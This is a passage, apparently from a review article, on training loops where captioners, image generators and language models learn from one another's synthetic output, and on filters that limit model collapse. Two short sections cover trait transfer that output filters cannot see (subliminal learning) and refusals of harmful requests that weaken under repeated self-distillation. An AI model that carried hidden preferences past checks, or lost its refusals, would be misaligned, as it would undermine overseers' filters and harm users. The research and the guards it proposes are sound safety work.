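| Accept nothing | 9.8% |

Models that accepted messages at random did no better than guessing, so it mattered which messages the listener accepted, not just how many. The filtered models also used about 91 different messages, compared with 3.5 for models that accepted everything. These are averages over three runs with very small text models. Pretrained captioners already share a language, so random rejection might harm them less.

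The filter also works less well when the two models represent images differently. The success rate was 75.5% with identical image encoders, 62.0% with two encoders of different sizes from the same family (the pairing used in the table), and 35.5% with encoders that represented images in very different ways. In that last pairing, the models shared only 11 messages on average, compared with 78 for identical encoders, and the messages suited one model's image representations better than the other's.

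### Three or more models

Matsui and colleagues left larger groups of captioners to future work, but *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) already extends the naming game to larger groups by letting a group act as the speaker. Two models play the ordinary game for T steps, and the sign they end up with becomes the proposal to a third. The sign that results from the three-model game can then become the proposal to a fourth, and so on.

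As T grows, the process converges on the posterior given every model's observations. The number of exchanges needed to name an object grows as T to the power N − 1, where N is the number of models. With four models and T = 10, that is about 1,000 exchanges per object. Inukai and colleagues therefore also tried T = 1, which makes the number of exchanges proportional to N. This removes the guarantee of convergence but worked about as well in their experiments.

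One experiment had four models and five groups of data points. Each model received a single coordinate, on which two of the groups looked the same, so none could separate all five alone. Models that used the acceptance test scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on the adjusted Rand index. Models that never communicated scored between 0.60 and 0.67, and models that accepted everything scored below 0.01.

A second experiment gave each model photographs of household objects taken from a different range of angles. Models that accepted everything agreed perfectly on the signs but formed the worst categories, scoring 0.47 compared with about 0.60 for models that used the filter. Agreement between models is therefore a poor measure of whether they have learned anything correct.

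*Atom as an Agent* (Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated magnet. Each site proposes a value for a shared variable based on its own spin, and neighbouring sites assess the proposal. The sites started with random weights and learned a common magnetic pattern. This suggests that a group can apply the test through local exchanges, but the sites are far simpler than captioning models.

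### Limits of the argument

For captions, the cancellation in the acceptance ratio is only approximate, because a speaker's decoder need not match the posterior that its text encoder implies. Ochiai and colleagues measured the mismatch by ranking the same candidate messages by each. At the start, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.03 and agreed on the best message less than 1% of the time. After 40 rounds, the correlation was about 0.77, and they agreed on the best message 65% to 70% of the time. Pretrained captioners may start out more consistent than these randomly initialised models.

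Despite the mismatch, the simplified test still works as a sampler, but with a different target. By the Metropolis-Hastings formula, while both models stay fixed, it samples from q(c) p(z_listener | c), the speaker's actual output distribution reweighted by the listener's likelihood. Any bias in the speaker's decoder, such as overuse of stock phrases, therefore carries over. In the game by Ochiai and colleagues, the speaker's sampling settings also rule out the least probable tokens at each position. The listener can't restore rare words removed this way, because it can only accept or reject what the speaker proposes.

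Another difficulty is that the models change as they learn. Okumura and colleagues explain that, on average, each step of a Metropolis-Hastings sampler brings the distribution of signs closer to the target or leaves it no further away. This holds for a fixed target. In the original naming game, the sampler draws the models' parameters as well as the signs, so the overall target stays fixed while the models learn. Captioners instead learn by ordinary fine-tuning, and each update moves the target.

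In principle, this could make the models count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose that both models in the three-caption example learned the filtered mix of 58%, 25% and 17% perfectly, and used it as both the speaker's probabilities and the listener's likelihoods. The next target would contain "frisbee" 79% of the time, and the one after that 96%, although neither model had learned anything new about the image. Variety would shrink much faster than through chance alone. Real updates are smaller than in this extreme example, and replay pulls the models back towards their original captions. But the captioning results don't include a count of distinct captions, which could show whether a milder form of this effect occurs.

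The test does not check fluency either. In the exact derivation, the prior p(c) makes ungrammatical captions improbable, but it enters through the speaker's posterior and cancels with the speaker's other terms. The test then measures only how well the caption fits the image under the listener's model, so the listener could accept a jumble of correct nouns if the speaker proposed one. Fluency therefore depends on the speaker's decoder, which is itself learning from generated captions. This problem is still theoretical, since the filtered captions that Matsui and colleagues print are fluent. Replay of human captions may be part of the reason.

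The most serious gap is mistakes that both models make. Suppose the speaker and the listener both wrongly favour "bat", with values of 0.6 for "bat" and 0.2 for each of two alternatives. Multiplying the models' values and normalising gives a target with "bat" in 82% of cases, so the filter makes the shared mistake more common than it was in either model. The formula treats the two models as independent sources of evidence, but both captioners receive the same photograph and may have learned from similar data. Where they are wrong for the same reason, their agreement adds no evidence, and neither model's likelihood can reveal the mistake.

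## Filters that use information from outside the pair

If both captioners make the same mistake, correcting it requires information from outside the pair, such as human captions, an answer key or a judge with different training. But an outside filter also makes errors, and captioners that rely on it for many rounds can learn them.

### A captioner and a separate judge

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind in *BLIP* to deal with unreliable alt-text on millions of web images. They fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained vision-language model on COCO's human captions, one to write captions and the other to tell whether a text matches an image. The captioner then wrote a new caption for each web image, and the filter removed poor matches from both the alt-text and the new captions. They then trained a new model on the remaining texts and the human captions.

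With 14 million images, the new model ranked a correct caption first for 80.6% of COCO test images, compared with 78.4% for a model trained on the original texts. Using the captioner or the filter alone gave smaller gains, to 79.1% or 79.7%. Repeating the original texts to match the length of training gave 78.3%, so the improvement did not come from extra training.

The researchers then tried a version in which the captioner and the filter shared most of their parameters. The filter rejected 8% of captions instead of 25%, and the new model's score fell to 79.8%, about the same as with only one of the two modules. Li and colleagues mainly blame confirmation bias, since a filter that shares parameters with the captioner is less likely to reject its bad captions. Better captions could also have lowered the rejection rate, but they should have raised the new model's score. The differences are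 small and the paper reports no repeated runs, but all eight retrieval and captioning scores fell.

The separate filter was not very independent of the captioner. Both started from the same weights and learned from the same human captions, so the filter could miss mistakes that came from their shared pretraining. But fine-tuning the two separately, for different tasks, was enough to make the filter useful.

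A good filter also makes it practical to generate riskier captions. The filter rejected 19% of captions when the captioner always searched for the most probable one and 25% when it sampled more freely, but the new model scored higher with freer sampling (80.6% compared with 79.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that the more varied captions contained more new information. They ran only one round of captioning and filtering, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last in a loop.

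### How accurate a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good an imperfect filter must be in a simple case. A generator gives each example one of two labels and is wrong with probability p. The filter keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. The training set then contains correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. Correct labels are in the majority if

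p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The researchers proved that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the filtered examples becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold, but above it learns to give every example the opposite of its true label.

For example, suppose the generator mislabels 600 of 1,000 examples. Without a filter, ψ/φ is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so training fails. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%. It keeps 360 correct and 180 wrong examples, which is enough for the classifier to learn the right rule. Rejecting examples at random leaves ψ/φ at 1 no matter how many are discarded, which fits the failure of random rejection in the game with invented messages.

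Captions are harder to filter than this suggests. As Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, the theory treats errors as random noise in the labels. A captioner's errors, however, are often systematic. If a captioner gets 95% of pictures right but always calls a frisbee a bat, its captions easily meet the condition overall but still teach the wrong word for frisbees. To prevent this, the condition would have to hold separately for pictures of frisbees.

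Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. After 200,000 training examples, its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct in only 19.2%, so the model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first.

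The researchers then trained new transformers on the first one's answers. Ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times as much data, produced a worse model than the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the original when the threshold 1/(1 + ψ/φ) reached about 0.65, where the checker still let through roughly half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. A weaker checker than the theory requires was therefore enough. This may be because wrong numerical answers differ from one another, while in the two-label case all errors on an example agree.

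### A better writer can be a worse judge

A second experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a dataset of articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- **Human reference:** keep the summaries that share the most words with the human versions.
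- **Stronger model:** keep the summaries with the lowest perplexity under a fine-tuned Llama-3, which writes better summaries than Llama-2.
- **Self-selection:** keep the summaries with the lowest perplexity under the Llama-2 model that wrote them.
- **Random selection:** choose summaries without judging them.

Selecting summaries using human references worked best. A model trained on the best eighth of the generated summaries outperformed one trained on the full set of human summaries. Selection by Llama-3 was no better than random selection, but when the generator selected from its own summaries, the resulting model outperformed the original.

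Here, unlike in BLIP, the model that wrote the summaries was better at selecting them than an outside model. The results only appear to conflict, because self-selection here chose among articles, not among rival summaries of the same article. Feng and colleagues suggest that it favoured examples that were easy to learn, and that the larger pool of articles brought in new information. In the eigenvalue task, where the model had to choose among its own answers to one problem, self-selection didn't help. A captioner choosing between "frisbee" and "bat" for a given picture is also choosing among answers to one problem.

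Perplexity is also a narrow test of a judge because it measures how predictable a summary is, not whether it fits the article. Llama-3 might have done better if the researchers had asked it to look for errors. Before training starts, it helps to measure how often a judge keeps good and bad examples, because Feng and colleagues found that the threshold calculated from these rates predicted the final results well, whereas the judge's own writing ability did not.

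### Repeated filtering and the filter's own biases

A filter that helps once may not keep helping. Yi and colleagues studied repeated filtering in linear regression, where a model estimates a list of numbers θ that relates inputs x to outputs y. The filter has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The left side is the gap between the example's output and the output the filter expects. A smaller r makes the filter stricter, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. In each round, the current model generates examples, the filter removes some, and the researchers fit the next model to the rest.

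Filtering removes extreme examples, which reduces random error, but it also pulls the model towards θ_c, which adds a bias if θ_c is wrong. In the first round, the reduction in random error can easily outweigh the bias. Yi and colleagues proved that over many rounds the model converges to θ_c, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The filter's strictness affects only how fast this happens.

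Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round moves the model a fifth of the remaining distance to 11, it reaches about 10.0 after five rounds and 10.7 after ten. Its error falls from 2 to almost zero, then rises towards 1. Someone who stopped after five rounds would wrongly conclude that the filter's estimate was accurate.

The researchers found similar early gains in two neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A judge trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the images for each digit. The generator's FID, where lower is better, fell to 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without a filter, quality dropped sharply. The judge had in effect passed on information from real images that the generator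 had never seen. Judges trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, and some eventually led to worse quality. Even the strongest judge tended to reject the kinds of image that the generator drew poorly, which limited variety.

In the other test, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the summaries closest to the human ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while without a filter they stayed around the starting level. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the summary filter needed a human summary of every article. Most loops would not have those summaries.

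A filter based on preferences can narrow a model's output even when everything it accepts is correct. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) explains that repeated selection by a single reward can make a model lose diversity even if its outputs are varied at first. Mixing in real data only partly restores that diversity, so the paper proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. A captioning pair also alternates between two judges, which might have a similar effect if their preferences differ enough. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that when many people who disagree select the outputs, retraining converges to a fixed point if each batch includes reference data and people can choose from an unlimited number of candidates.

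With two models, selecting data for one also affects the other. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed pairs that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, with people selecting some of the generated examples. Under standard mathematical assumptions, the pair settles at a single stable point if both models receive enough real data, but that point need not be good for both. In simulation, more human selection for one model improved that model's score. It also improved the other model's score when the influence between them was weak, but lowered it when the influence was strong.

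The paper also contains a two-dimensional example in which human selection lowers the score of the model it is meant to improve. That example is less convincing because the pair would never settle at its fixed point. One eigenvalue of the combined update is about −1.64, so any deviation in that direction grows by about 64% each round.

Checking answers also doesn't control which questions a model practises. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic maths problems and estimated how good it was at individual skills. It got better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra. The researchers then generated new problems aimed at the model's weaknesses and chose those on which its answers were uncertain.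 This method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, while a standard way of generating problems raised it to 71.5%. The gain is modest, but answer checking cannot explain the difference, because a strong external model checked the answers for this method and the alternatives.

### Two students that tutor each other

In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) combined an answer key with feedback from a peer. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, on chemistry, physics or materials science, then paired copies with different strengths. Each pair trained on questions from both of its subjects, in turns:

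1. The student writes eight answers to a question.
2. The tutor writes a short critique of each answer without giving the solution.
3. A copy of the student reads the critique along with one of the student's own correct answers, if there is one.
4. The student learns to match, without that help, the probabilities its better-informed copy gives to each token.
5. After a set number of updates, the models swap roles.

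Steps 3 and 4 are a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The tutor influences the student only by changing what the student's copy predicts. The student doesn't train directly on the tutor's text, unlike a listener that trains on a speaker's captions.

Two filters apply to the feedback. The first allows a model to act as tutor only if its scores are close to the better model's in both subjects. For each subject, the researchers divide the model's shortfall by the better score, and the two results must total no more than 0.2. The second filter makes the tutor name a concept from the question before writing its critique, and discards the critique if that concept isn't in the question. Without this rule, a tutor once responded to a question about a swinging oscillator with comments on the density of materials.

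The table gives each student's average percentage score in the pair's two subjects. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. "Self-distillation alone" means the same training without a tutor.

| Subjects | Student stronger in | Start | GRPO | Self-distillation alone | With a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and physics | Materials | 56.6 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
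| Materials and physics | Physics | 53.8 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 60.2 |
| Chemistry and materials | Chemistry | 56.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| Chemistry and materials | Materials | 51.4 | 61.2 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Physics and chemistry | Physics | 44.5 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| Physics and chemistry | Chemistry | 52.5 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Training with a tutor raised scores by 10.3 points on average. But the better of the two solo methods raised them by 8.8 points, and all the methods use the answer key, so most of the improvement came from training on questions with checkable answers. Scores with the tutor were 0.2 to 2.5 points higher than with the better solo method, and about 3.5 points higher on average than with self-distillation alone.

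The tutor also seems to have reduced forgetting. Self-distillation alone lowered the scores of three of the six students in their stronger subject. For instance, the materials student paired with the chemistry student fell from 65.1% to 60.0% in materials science without a tutor, but rose to 66.4% with one. But GRPO also avoided this loss, and it used no peer.

Tutors that failed the competence test turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as those that passed. On questions that a student had answered correctly only once in eight attempts, even tutors that passed turned the correct answer into a wrong one 14% of the time, compared with 22% for those that failed. Restricting weak tutors to their best subject did not solve the problem. The competence test relies on questions with known answers, so the method would be hard to transfer to captions, which rarely have a single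 correct answer.

### Training on joint answers

In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had several models produce one joint answer to each question and then trained each model on those answers. They repeated the process with the improved models, for three cycles in all. They tried several ways of producing the joint answer, including debate, sending each question to the most suitable model, averaging the models' next-token probabilities and merging their parameters.

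Over 15 tasks, including mathematics, factual knowledge and safety, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the joint systems by 14.9%. Training on an equal mix of the joint answers, the strongest model's answers and the model's own answers worked better than training on the joint answers alone.

The researchers relied less on answer keys here than in peer tutoring. They had to score the models' answers during training to send questions to the right model, but merging parameters with equal weights doesn't require scores. In every version, though, they used a separate set of test questions to choose the best of the three cycles, so if a model improved in the first cycle and then got worse, the reported result would show only the improvement.

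On a set of competition maths problems, three specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B initially averaged 77.4%, while the merged model scored only 71.4%. Yet after training on the merged model's answers, the individual models averaged 81.9%. This gain is hard to explain by the quality of those answers. Perhaps the models benefited from practice on similar questions or learned a more suitable answer format. A control in which each model trained only on its own answers would help to separate these effects from what the models learned from each other.

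The specialised models also became more alike in ability. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 7.1 points to 0.4 when the joint answers came from the question-routing method. Adding each model's own answers to the training mix did not prevent this, and the standard deviation was still only 0.5 points. In a group of three models that did not all share a base model, the spread in maths scores hardly changed. Similar scores do not prove that models make the same mistakes, but if they do, the group is less able to catch those mistakes.

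### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can only remove what it can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another's preferences from data that contains no visible trace of them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

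It occurs mainly when developers made the teacher and student from the same pretrained network, called the base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the base model's parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with each parameter.

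Now a student with parameters θ₀ takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is

η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. So the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if their outputs already agree, does not move. This is true whether the input is a picture, a question about cats or a list of numbers.

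If the student has a different base model, its parameters do not correspond one-to-one with the teacher's, and its J differs. It can still learn to continue the numbers as the teacher does, but there is no general reason for the same training step to also give it the teacher's preference for cats.

The calculation covers only one small step, and moving towards the teacher overall does not guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait. In the cat experiment, the trait came from a prompt, so the argument applies only to the extent that a small change in parameters could have the same effect as the prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the phenomenon to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Matsui and colleagues used for their captioners. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

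Peers that share a base model need more than a filter that checks their outputs. If one has an unwanted preference, it could pass it on through captions that are accurate, fluent and unrelated to that preference. The specialised models in both peer-training studies share a base. The risk is more direct when models train on joint answers, because the tutored students learn only from the predictions of their own copies. Using peers with different bases should make this transfer less likely and would also make their errors more varied, but some ways of combining models, such as merging parameters, need a common base.

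### Refusals that weaken over repeated training

A model can also acquire a bad trait that its first teacher did not have. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that models that refused harmful requests became more likely to answer them after repeated self-distillation. The extra information in each round was harmless, and the models' first responses were safe.

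In the main experiments, the training prompts were harmful requests that the models initially refused. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not weaken refusals in preliminary tests, but specially selected ones did. Data that looks entirely harmless can therefore weaken refusals, although this result does not show that ordinary harmless data usually does.

The researchers hypothesize that the extra information slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response, where a refusal normally begins, and that each round amplifies the change. They tested models from two families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared sizes in one family, and its larger models changed more.

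Performance in mathematics and instruction following did not decline in the main experiments, so a filter or test based on ability would probably have missed the problem. Regularly comparing the pair's refusals with those of the original models on a fixed set of requests can guard against it. This check is especially important for peer tutoring, because its students also learn by self-distillation and Byeon and colleagues tested them only on science questions.

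## A captioning model and an image generator trained together

Keeping one model frozen is another way to bring outside information into a loop, because a frozen model retains what it learned from human data. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) tested this on BLIP-2, which writes captions for images, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions. A captioned image is a training example for either model, so each can supply data to the other.

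The researchers started with 1,000 COCO photographs and their human captions and ran ten generations of training. They updated all of each model's parameters, whereas Matsui and colleagues trained only a small LoRA correction. The researchers use "model collapse" to mean that a model performs worse as it repeatedly trains on generated data. They measured this with FID for images, where lower is better, and BLEU@4 for captions.

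### One generation in each arrangement

In the simplest arrangement, each model trains alone, on pairs that combine its own output with an original caption or photograph. Stable Diffusion generates a picture for each of the 1,000 human captions, then trains on those pictures and captions. BLIP-2 captions the 1,000 photographs, then trains on the photographs with its own captions.

With a frozen partner, one generation for Stable Diffusion has four steps:

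1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture for each caption.
2. A frozen BLIP-2 writes a new caption for each picture.
3. Stable Diffusion trains on the pictures and their new captions.
4. The new captions become the prompts for the next generation.

When BLIP-2 is being trained, it writes the captions and a frozen Stable Diffusion generates new pictures for them. Neither setup uses the original half of the data after the first generation.

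Joint training follows the same steps, except that the partner model also trains on the generated pairs before it writes the new captions or generates the new pictures.

### Scores after ten generations

The last row of the table is a control in which each model trained for just as long on data from its original, pretrained version.

| Arrangement | FID of Stable Diffusion | BLEU@4 of BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
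| Alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| With a frozen partner | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both trained | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| Alone, on data from the pretrained version only | 242.1 | 0.039 |

Training with a frozen partner and joint training differ only in whether the partner learns, which makes them the cleanest comparison. Joint training raised FID by 40% and cut BLEU@4 by more than two thirds compared with the frozen partner.

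The comparison with training alone is harder to interpret, because a model that trains alone still uses the human captions or photographs. Stable Diffusion did better with a frozen partner, even without the human captions. The jointly trained models had neither the original data nor a stable partner, and either absence could have contributed to their low scores.

Ten generations of copying left Stable Diffusion only 11 FID points worse than a control that had the same amount of training on the pretrained model's output. For BLIP-2, copying more than halved the score, but the control scored slightly higher than the version with a frozen partner. The captioning results therefore give no reason to prefer a frozen partner to reusing captions from the pretrained model.

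All the BLEU scores are very low. On the 0-to-100 scale, the best in this table is 3.9, while the COCO model of Matsui and colleagues started at 31.61. One reason is that BLIP-2's captions were much longer than COCO's from the start, which reduces the overlap even when the captions are correct. The FID scores are also poor, but FID tends to be higher with only a few hundred images, so these values are useful only for comparisons within the study.

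The researchers give a spread of 0.012 for BLIP-2 alone and 0.018 with a frozen partner, so the 0.015 difference between the two scores could be noise. The FID difference is more convincing, at 30 points with spreads of 5.4 and 8.2. These spreads probably describe variation between groups of test images, as in the paper's graphs, not between repeated training runs. The joint results have no error bars. Their FID is so much higher that chance differences between test images are unlikely to explain it, but a single unlucky training run could.

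The training was also intense for such a small dataset. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of updates, Stable Diffusion made about 16 passes over its 1,000 examples in each generation, and BLIP-2 made about 32. Hu and colleagues saw signs of overfitting even when BLIP-2 trained on human captions. A larger dataset or a gentler method such as LoRA might change the size of the effects and their order.

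The main text names Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the results and training settings are for version 1.4, so it is unclear which version produced the results. The two versions are closely related, so this probably matters little for the comparison between arrangements, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

### Why a frozen partner might help

Hu and colleagues describe the frozen model as an anchor. It still connects words and pictures as it did after learning from human data. If both models change, each can learn the other's errors and pass them back.

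Suppose Stable Diffusion generates a dinner plate when the caption asks for a frisbee. A frozen captioner will probably write "plate", so Stable Diffusion trains on a correctly labelled picture. In joint training, the captioner first trains on that picture with the caption "frisbee". If it learns to call plates frisbees, it will caption the picture "frisbee" too, and training on that caption reinforces Stable Diffusion's original mistake.

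This account fits both the scores and theoretical work in which a fixed source keeps errors from growing without limit. But the researchers did not trace individual mistakes from one model to the other, and they report joint scores only for the tenth generation.

They suggest another reason for the benefit. During pretraining, Stable Diffusion learned to connect ordinary captions with real photographs. Training it to connect the same captions with its own pictures creates a conflict, which a new caption avoids. To test this idea, they put a fixed phrase in front of the human captions. "Synthetic image of" lowered FID from 253.2 to 244.5, "#" lowered it to 245.2, and "A bright image of" to 238.9.

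The last phrase produced almost half the improvement that a frozen partner did, without any second model. The gains from the other two are not much larger than the reported spreads. Still, part of the partner's apparent stabilising influence may come from the change of label. "Bright" may also have been fairly accurate, because the colours in the generated pictures became more intense over the generations.

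### A frozen partner does not guarantee diversity

*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a much simpler pair of models mathematically. The text model chooses from a fixed list of texts, picking text i with probability pᵢ. The image model has a separate bell curve for each text, from which it draws "images" that are just lists of numbers.

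To update the text model, they sample N texts and generate an image from each. They then calculate how likely each image is to have come from each text, and average these probabilities to get the text model's new pᵢ. They measure text diversity as H = 1 − Σpᵢ², the chance that two randomly chosen texts differ. With the image model frozen, the expected diversity after one update is

(1 − 1/N)H + (1/N)(1 − E[ΣZᵢ²]),

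where Zᵢ is the probability that a given image came from text i.

If each image could have come from only one text, one Zᵢ is 1 and the others are 0. The second term disappears, and diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N, as it was when two captioners copied the word "small" from each other. If all texts produce the same images, an image gives no information about its text, so Zᵢ equals pᵢ and no diversity is lost. In every other case, diversity falls more slowly than in the first case, but the text model still ends up using a single text.

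Freezing the text model does not save the image model either. The spread of images for text i shrinks at each update by a factor of about

1 − (d + 1)/(8(N + 1)pᵢ),

where d is the number of values in an image. In one of the simulations, d was 2 and N was 1,000. By this formula, the spread halves after about 630 updates for a text with a probability of 34%, but after only about 110 for a text with a probability of 6%. The average image for a text can also move, but the expected distance it moves has a limit.

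When both models train, each speeds up the other's loss of diversity. As the bell curves narrow, images become easier to match to their texts, so the text model loses diversity at close to the maximum rate. As some texts become rarer, the image model trains on fewer examples of them, and their images lose variety faster. Gao and Li agree with Hu and colleagues that training both models is worse than training one, but in Gao and Li's analysis, freezing one model only delays the loss.

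Keeping image diversity from disappearing requires new data from outside the two models. In a simulation with a single text, one outside image for every 1,000 generated ones was enough.

As in the example of the word "small", sampling error alone acts too slowly to explain the damage Hu and colleagues found within ten generations. With 1,000 samples per update, the text model can lose at most about 1% of its expected diversity in ten updates.

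### Images lose variety while captions gain it

The theory also predicts that text becomes less diverse, but Hu and colleagues found that BLIP-2's captions became more diverse. They studied this with each model training alone, so it is unclear whether the same happens in joint training.

As expected, Stable Diffusion's images became less varied. The spread of their CLIP vectors shrank four times as fast as it did when the model trained on real COCO data. Background details disappeared, along with objects that the captions did not mention.

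BLIP-2's captions became more varied by the same measure. By the tenth generation, the model used about 200 more different tokens on the test images than a version trained on human captions, and about 100 more than the control trained on captions from the pretrained model. Its perplexity rose sharply, which the researchers interpret as the model spreading its probability over more tokens. In Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiments, by contrast, generated text became more predictable.

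The captions got worse despite the extra variety. Grammar deteriorated, and BLEU@4 and METEOR fell faster than in either comparison version. A growing vocabulary can reflect richer descriptions or misused words. If BLIP-2 occasionally samples an unlikely word and then trains on it, the word becomes more likely in the next generation. Counting distinct words, which was not done in the captioning game, would therefore also require checking whether the words make sense.

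Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to pictures containing far more detail than their captions. Training a captioner to match pictures may therefore make its text more varied, while training an image generator to match captions removes whatever the captions leave out. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the accumulation of errors. BLIP-2 also received the same varied photographs in every generation, which may have kept its captions from becoming alike. Gao and Li's text model cannot show this growth in variety, because it can only change how often it uses the texts on its list.

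Much of the damage did not show up in CLIP-Score. For BLIP-2, the score rose until the third generation, surpassing that of the human captions, and then slowly fell. For Stable Diffusion, it kept rising as the images lost variety, since a picture with nothing but the objects in its caption matches that caption closely. CLIP mostly responds to objects and their properties and is not very sensitive to grammar, so a caption can list the right objects in broken English and still get a high score.

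The small rise in CLIP-Score after filtering in the captioning game therefore cannot rule out a decline in grammar.

### Mixing models and sampling settings

Hu and colleagues also had a second, frozen model of the same kind generate part of the training data. Data from another version of Stable Diffusion lowered the tenth-generation FID from 253.2 to 207.3, and data from Flux.1, a newer image generator, lowered it to 194.2. For BLIP-2, captions from MiniCPM, another vision-language model, raised BLEU@4 from 0.017 to 0.071.

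These results were better than those with a frozen partner of the opposite kind. The researchers credit the diversity of the models, but the second model was also a stable source, and Flux.1 was probably a better one. Stability alone does not fully explain the results, because the control that used only the pretrained model's data had an FID of 242.1. A test with a second model that also trains would help separate these effects. The Flux.1 and MiniCPM results have no error bars, and the paper gives two different version numbers for MiniCPM.

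Varying a single model's sampling settings helped less. For images, the researchers varied the guidance scale. A higher scale makes Stable Diffusion follow the caption more closely but produce less varied images. Mixing two scales lowered FID to 241.3. For captions, they varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Mixing two temperatures raised BLEU@4 to 0.024, well within the reported spread. The settings that gave the best images or captions at the start usually also gave the best ones after ten generations. Choosing the settings with the most variety was not the best approach.

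More computation per image also helped. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. In the first generation, image quality stopped improving after about 50 steps, but by the tenth generation, models that had used more steps throughout produced better images. Small flaws that hardly affect the first batch can evidently build up when a model trains on them repeatedly.

### More intense colours and more women

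The colours in Stable Diffusion's images became more saturated, or intense, even when the model trained on real photographs, but this happened faster when it trained on its own output.

Hu and colleagues also measured how the gender balance of people in the images changed. They removed gendered examples from the training data, then used the model to generate 100 images of people in each of ten occupations. A classifier labelled more of the people as women after ten generations than at the start, even in occupations where most were already women. So the model was not simply amplifying whichever gender was more common.

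The researchers suspected that the model associated intense colours with women. They repeated the training but reduced the saturation of the images after each generation, and for most occupations the proportion of women moved back towards its original level. This is better evidence for the association than the two trends coinciding. However, the gender classifier might itself be more likely to label a person in a highly saturated image as a woman. Adjusting the colours of the test images without retraining the model would show how much of the shift came from the classifier.

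### Passing images and captions without training

Captions and images can also drift without any training. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran two frozen models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in up to 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They repeated this cycle 100 times from each of 100 varied starting prompts, at seven temperatures.

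One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious room, and ended with a red colour scheme. The 700 runs ended in similar kinds of scene, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, though that number depends partly on the clustering method, and some groups, such as landscapes and animals, are broad. The instruction to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic scenery.

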